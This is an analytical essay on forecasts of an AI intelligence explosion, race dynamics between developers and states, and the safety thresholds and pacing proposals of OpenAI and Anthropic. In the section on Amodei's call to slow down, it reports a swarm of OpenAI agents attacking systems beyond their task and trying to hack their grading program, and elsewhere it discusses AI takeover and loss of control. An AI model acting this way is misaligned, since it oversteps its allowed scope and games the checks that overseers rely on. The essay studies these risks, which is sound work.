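The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might take over AI research at a leading American company and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games and expert comments for each version. They later added a second ending, in which the developers slow down.

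*AI 2027* treats 2027 as the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but its team's median dates (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened) were later. The title led many readers to think the team expected it in 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The other members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means that about four out of five possible futures would be slower.

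In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts in February 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's year of rapid takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

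The results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The average also depends on how the predictions are counted. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions together, but counting each one separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

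AI's contribution to AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was well behind the forecast. At the end of 2025, the forecasters put it at about the level they had originally assumed for early 2025, when their scenario begins.

### Longer dates, then shorter ones

The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that has revised its dates several times since. The table follows Kokotajlo's forecasts, except for the last row, which gives the view of everyone who wrote the update. The event being forecast differs from row to row, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

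| Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median of 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely during 2027 |

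The later dates came from a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed some of the delay three months later.

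In November, new evidence about the same assumption moved the dates much earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

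They checked the new date in several ways. Projecting the recent improvement in AI's research judgement forward in a straight line gave July or September 2027 for AI that can replace the best researchers. Projecting Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and projecting staff reports of research uplift gave mid-2028. None of these projections includes any further speedup from automation. A forecast of automated research in 2027 therefore doesn't depend on self-sustaining acceleration, and won't prove that such acceleration has begun if it comes true.

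Lifland and colleagues also went back to their old model, kept only the simulated futures in which AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November 2026, and found a median date of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth in AI's contribution. This filtering makes sense if the model is sound and one of its less likely cases has occurred. But an outcome to which the model gave less than a 4% chance is also a reason to suspect the model. They looked for its mistakes and reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their analysis might contain errors.

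The new date depends heavily on a single estimate with a wide range. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were only 1.3. If AI were responsible for 80% of that, its multiplier would be a little over 1.2. Ryan Greenblatt and others had expected that before the report, so most of the reason for moving the date would disappear.

### Curves that hardly notice where they start

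The original AI 2027 model relied on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Some of its simulated curves reached infinity at a finite date, as von Foerster's did.

Suppose that the first doubling of the time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Fifteen doublings then take about 40 months, thirty take about 48, and infinitely many take 50. If a forecaster decides that automating research requires a time horizon 33,000 times longer than first thought, the number of doublings needed rises from fifteen to thirty, but the date moves by only eight months. The date depends far more on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter than on any measurement of what AI can do today.

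Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accept that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend. A published graph of the original forecast also contained an error. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model itself. The same observations can therefore make the forecast look much too fast or almost exactly right.

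The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the original model at length. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares the model to a military war game, which can improve planning without predicting how a war will go. It recommends plans that would still work if AI arrived very soon, and advises against actions that would backfire badly if it didn't. This is a reasonable defence of taking an early date seriously, but a much weaker reason to stake everything on it.

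### Asking experts

In a pilot study that METR ran in 2025, AI experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, gave 8%. Anthropic's pace has now roughly doubled, which makes 8% look low, but the question is still open.

Other forecasters have been much bolder. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Christiano, who had long expected a slow takeoff, revised his predictions in a series of talks in November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Christiano does not claim that this is likely. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that fully automates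 AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

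Forecasts have erred in both directions. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by year's end, and it reached 81%. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. The scenario AI 2027 was also too fast on most of its measurable predictions for 2025. Outcomes have mostly fallen between the scenario's predictions and those of superforecasters.

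Eighteen months is a short record, and the questions in it are not independent. If AI improves unexpectedly quickly, a forecaster who was too cautious about mathematics will probably have been too cautious about coding. Dozens of wrong answers may therefore reflect one mistake. The record is good evidence that people should expect faster progress on tasks like those in the questions. But none of the questions covered whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, and forecasters have no record on that.

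### Shared evidence and changing targets

Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when they rely on the same information. Many of the revisions in November 2026 followed METR's report, and several of the AI Futures Project's methods use data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, many of these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Cotra also starts from METR's report, and calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year under a simple extrapolation in which each speed-up leads to another.

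The people who publish dates are also self-selected. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion soon is more likely to spend years forecasting one, or to work at an AI company, than someone who finds the idea far-fetched. Employees of AI companies have a financial interest in AI being important, but they also see internal results that outsiders don't, so that interest isn't enough reason to dismiss their forecasts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, describes himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it. Superforecasters have fewer such ties, but most of them earned their reputations on political questions, where predicting little change is often a good strategy.

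Forecasts of different events are easy to confuse. Clark said at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026 that the early stages of the singularity had begun, but his 60% forecast is for something that hasn't happened yet. Mowshowitz lists several events people may mean when they give a date, including AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction. These could be years apart, and one could happen without the others.

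Even careful definitions can be hard to apply. The AI Futures Project counts coding as fully automated when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A company might make that choice while its engineers were still doing valuable work. Outsiders also can't directly observe which option a company would prefer, since no company is likely to face the choice.

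### What could be tested by the end of 2027?

A fair test would choose the measurements now. METR found that Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before. METR, or another group with access, could repeat the calculation in October 2027 with the same method and baseline.

| Pace in the year to October 2027 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Close to the old rate | The speed-up was mostly a one-off gain |
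| Still about double | AI is helping, but its contribution has stopped growing |
| Four times the old rate or more | AI's contribution is growing quickly, and may sustain itself |

Only a large change would be convincing, because the present figure has a wide margin of error. The analysts would also need to account for growth in staff and computing power, since a company with twice as many chips could speed up without a feedback loop.

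Cunningham and colleagues could run a more direct test by repeating their calculation for the models of 2027 and checking whether each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index then adds the roughly 15% to research productivity that self-sustaining acceleration requires. For a good estimate, they would need developers to disclose how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Developers could report these as totals without revealing their discoveries.

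The dates will also provide a test, though a lopsided one. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and the other gives 5%. If it happens, the bolder forecaster should get about 91% of that person's trust. If it doesn't, the bolder forecaster should still get about 34%, having also given a 50% chance that it wouldn't. If 2027 passed without such AI, that would count heavily against anyone who was nearly certain of that year, but hardly at all against Kurzweil's forecast of 2045.

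The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI development. If developers or governments do, it may still be unclear in 2028 whether the forecast was right.

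## Why would belief in a threshold make rivals race?

Whether developers slow down depends partly on what they think a rival would gain by carrying on without them. If the leader only gets to sell the best product for a few months, the others can be careful without losing much. But people who expect an intelligence explosion often think the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough for what Bostrom called "complete world domination". The leader might choose not to dominate anyone, but nobody else could stop it if it tried.

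### How a small lead could grow

The table adds a rival to the three earlier cases in which AI does all the research and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months. The rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind, so the leader's algorithms are already twice as efficient as the rival's when the rival starts. The table shows the gap between them once the leader's algorithms have improved a thousandfold.

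| Return to research (*r*) | Leader's efficiency compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times |
| 1 | 2 times |
| 1.25 | 8 times |

The rival stays six months behind, but the gap widens when progress is speeding up, because the leader makes more progress in each six-month period. With an *r* of 1.25, the gap grows from 8-fold to 32-fold in less than six more months, whereas with an *r* of 0.8, the rival has almost caught up. A lead therefore matters much more to people who think that AI research will pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

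This calculation assumes that rivals learn nothing from each other. In practice they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and may steal finished AI models. If these exchanges sustain the explosion, as they can in Burtsev's model, the explosion would speed up the followers too.

A large technical gap might still not bring military dominance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that superintelligence would have to increase military power too suddenly for other states to interfere or build their own superintelligence, and would also have to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating. Some analysts fear that AI could prevent retaliation by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist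 James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. A sceptic writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that Chinese developers would probably follow close behind American ones, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

### What second place is worth

Belief in a decisive advantage makes coming second look much worse. Suppose two developers are equally likely to be first, and first place is worth 100. One of them could skip a safety step, which would raise its chance of being first from 50% to 70% but add a 5% risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0.

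In an ordinary market, second place might be worth 80. The developer can then expect ½ × 100 + ½ × 80 = 90 if it is careful and 0.95 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80) = 89.3 if it skips the step, so being careful is slightly better.

If the winner will dominate everyone else, second place might be worth only 10. Taking the step now has an expected value of 55, and skipping it has an expected value of 69.4. The developer does better by skipping it as long as the added risk is below about 25%.

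| Value of second place | Largest added risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 80 | 4% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 10 | 25% |

A developer can think domination is unlikely and still race. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that second place will be worth 10 and an 80% chance that second place will be worth 80, for an average of 66. Racing then has an expected payoff of 85.3, compared with 83 for being careful.

The other developer can make the same calculation. If both skip the step, neither gains on the other, and the combined risk of disaster is about 10%. With second place worth 10, each can expect about 50, which is less than the 55 each would get if both were careful. But a developer that stayed careful while its rival raced could expect only 35. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. If second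 place is worth 80 instead, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does.

These results assume that disaster is only slightly worse than defeat. If the disaster were human extinction and the developer valued it at −1,000, the 5% risk would make racing a terrible choice. But people may not see extinction as that much worse than defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would rather accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI than fall behind.

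### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who choose how much safety to give up, whereas those in the example above could only keep or skip one safety step. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

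A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example, second place had a value of 80 or 10 out of 100, which means an enmity of 0.2 or 0.9.

Each team's capability varies randomly between 0 and μ (mu), so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

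Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. This is less strange than it sounds, because a team may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, three things follow:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- The extra risk only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*.

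Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the expected loss, which happens at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong, while its gain from cutting safety stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when all of them know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

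| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity increases the danger in every column. Knowledge also increases it compared with complete ignorance, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to cut precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake, so the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 50%, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 10%.

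Sharing information can make a race safer or more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that each know their own capability become safer if they also learn each other's. If they are bitter enemies and skill matters twice as much (μ = 2), the same exchange raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

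Adding teams can make a race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking big risks.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first AI decides the whole outcome, that safety precautions always slow a team down, and that every team understands the risks equally well. It supports only the narrower conclusion that if belief in a decisive advantage makes teams more afraid of one another's success, they will take more risks, even if they understand exactly what those risks are.

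*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, depicts this kind of race. The leading American company finds evidence that its best model is untrustworthy while a Chinese competitor is close behind. The American company's leaders believe they will "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop, according to *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay from Perry World House. In the "Race" ending they continue, and superintelligent AI goes on to dominate the galaxy. In the "Slowdown" ending, safety measures lead to a benign superintelligence. The story illustrates how fear of a rival could outweigh evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that real leaders would behave this way, because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose both the size of the lead and the characters' beliefs.

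### Why the same belief might argue against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. They then argue that the first state might not survive to benefit from that advantage.

First, rivals of the United States might attack. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have reason to sabotage or bomb the project before it was finished, and might hope to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this, and reject them all. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, but the project would need enormous data centres, and Soviet spies got into even the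 Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but they would expect that only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument for racing in 2024. He said that a healthy American lead would give the country time to make its AI safe. *Racing to the precipice* lends this some support, since a leader with a larger known lead can take more precautions. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, a lead large enough to leave time for safety would also invite an attack.

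Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over harmless-looking data centres. They think war would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a similar point about Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. If China saw the American lead becoming overwhelming, it might act while it still could.

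The second danger is that the winner loses control of its AI. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that no rival can keep up, which leaves the winner very little time to learn how to control it. Control methods that work on one generation of AI might fail on the next.

Third, the few people in charge of such a system would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies. They could stage a coup, for example. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States might destroy its democracy by racing to protect it.

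These dangers change the states' incentives. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of two states, and a state that races alone gets only 2 because it would probably be attacked or lose control. If both race, each gets 1, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. Each state does best by copying the other, which makes this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if a state sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will also hold back, but the required chance would be 50% if mutual restraint were worth only 3. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed violations. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

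The conclusion depends on how large the dangers are. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

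Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might accept a 10% risk of disaster even if it trusted its rival completely. Their argument is strongest against people who want to race purely for self-defence.

### Can talk of a race create one?

In a trust dilemma, a state races only because it thinks its rival will. Leaders who wrongly believe that a race has begun could therefore start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of describing AI development as a race from those of an actual race, and warn that people may cut corners on safety or come into conflict. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, identifies the perception of a race as the main danger, because it could lead every country to rush out unsafe systems.

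Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has since argued that the story is largely wrong about China. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AI to match people at most cognitive tasks soon. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that the race to build such AI was between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention superintelligence, and that the government has not combined the country's computing power in one project, as a serious state-led attempt would require.

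Some evidence supports the race story. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, says the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build it, though their companies have far less money than their American competitors. Also, much of the case against the race story comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, including the paper behind the Transformer article. Their claims about China's published priorities are well supported, but a government may not publish all of its plans.

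It is harder to establish whether race talk has changed China's behaviour. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said American talk of "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. A self-fulfilling race would begin this way, but this is only one person's account. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe a Chinese race to superintelligence as something that could happen if the story becomes widely believed.

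### Would rivals race anyway?

Companies and countries have many reasons to compete that are unrelated to a singularity. Elon Musk has said that AI companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor will crush any company that doesn't. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves accept that rivalry between the United States and China is inevitable for now. Bauschard, who criticizes the race story, thinks the United States needs AI to keep its economy competitive and to defend itself against new drones and cyberweapons.

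Several senior officials in the Trump administration have rejected the idea that human-level AI is close, according to Transformer, yet they still talk of winning the AI race. By winning, they mean having the rest of the world run on American technology, which they can want without believing in a threshold.

But in ordinary competition, a company that comes second this year can try again next year, which makes second place more valuable and large risks less attractive. In the earlier table, a developer would accept up to a 12% added risk of disaster if second place were worth 50, and up to 25% if it were worth 10. Developers who stopped believing in a threshold would still race, but they would no longer have a reason to take the largest risks.

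The belief also changes countries' goals. A country that wants customers for its technology has a reason to sell advanced chips to its rival, but if it expects the first superintelligence to dominate the world, it has a reason to withhold them.

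## What has the belief led AI developers to do?

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it worried the final stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

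OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a rival that shares its values and is ahead, and to help it instead. A company that expected an ordinary market would be unlikely to promise this. It makes more sense for people who think that whoever comes first may settle the outcome for everyone, though the charter mentions neither a singularity nor an intelligence explosion. The promise also leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom, because it judges for itself whether a rival meets the conditions. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast for AI that outperforms top experts comes close to the charter's trigger for helping a rival, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing.

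In the same charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society, because advocacy would not be enough. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, gives a similar reason for starting another company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it, so one careful developer could make the whole industry safer by publishing its safety methods, attracting people who care about them, and putting pressure on competitors to match it. He calls this a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

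Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic gives its competitors a reason to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". Neither can show how AI would have developed without Anthropic.

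### Automated research becomes a goal

OpenAI and Anthropic now openly aim to automate AI research, the step that would start an intelligence explosion. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might fail to meet them. In August 2026, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described the two companies as racing each other to automate AI research.

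Anthropic told investors much the same when it prepared to go public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement. He reports that Anthropic also claimed it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. A developer that expects its rivals to automate research therefore has a commercial reason to do so first, whether or not it expects an intelligence explosion to follow.

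Yet Anthropic also wrote in its 2026 report on AI that builds AI that slowing the technology would "likely be a good thing" if anyone could do so effectively. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the report in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### Thresholds for dangerous automation

The leading developers have published safety policies with thresholds for when automated AI research would become dangerous. Anthropic added one in October 2024 because it feared that AI able to advance AI development could bring progress too fast for the company to assess the risks. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives the 2025 versions of these two frameworks and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

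| Developer | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI does research better than people, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
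| Google DeepMind | AI progress speeds up substantially compared with the past, or AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a doubled pace would mean about 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

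Anthropic has clarified this test twice in 2026. The February wording could be read to mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that overall progress must double, which is harder because twice as much research labour usually brings less than twice as much progress. In July, it excluded cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if discoveries became so hard that progress would halve without AI, but AI kept it steady, the test would not be met, even though progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI.

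The July change is defensible, since Anthropic wants to detect the start of an explosion and a steady pace is not an explosion. But both changes made the test harder to meet while Anthropic's models were getting closer to meeting it. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already conceded that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the previous threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Mowshowitz, discussing the company's August 2026 risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, developers will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

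That report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. METR thought these models might already have crossed the threshold. One of Anthropic's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, which in the policy's example would mean growth of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately thought its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, and that METR would have preferred Anthropic to tell the public "roughly two" instead of less than two.

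METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Outside review has exposed weak arguments, but Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

### What happens if a developer crosses one?

Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, to pursue ambitious security projects, and to publish risk reports that outsiders review. It also recommends that every developer be able to show that even its chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic won't promise to meet such standards if its competitors don't.

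Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise because it thought that pausing alone could make the world less safe, by letting the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It now firmly promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

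Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the most dangerous situation in models of AI races. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even then. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left room to respond to what others do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had worked out suitable safeguards, but said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

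### Why Amodei wants slower progress

In September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that it could advance beyond people's ability to understand and control it. Second, he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group. The damage was small, but he worried that an equally misaligned swarm with the abilities he expected in 6–12 months could take over much of the internet.

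Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, and he compares using them to study the risks of advanced AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and could greatly reduce the danger if slower progress gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability.

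He still rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose its benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He proposes that developers first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an open letter, signed by more than 1,100 AI workers, that asked the US government to help pace AI development.

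In his essay of 30 November, Amodei argued that the law should require developers to wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. The wait would be 60–90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which AI builds its successors with no human intervention or understanding, but he doesn't want to ban more routine uses of AI in research.

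Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the wait by itself. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to projects that included alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and restricted internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

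### How much time do these steps buy?

The AI Futures Project tried to calculate the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, which assume that developers observe the waits throughout the takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
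| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start its training run in January with better algorithms than it had in November.

These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but even the longer wait would provide less than half a year, far short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as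 slowly as possible without losing the race.

They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures, because this would give developers a reason to make their models safer. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that developers can use for AI research. He thinks the science of assessing models' risks is too immature for regulators to avoid contested judgements about whether a particular model is safe.

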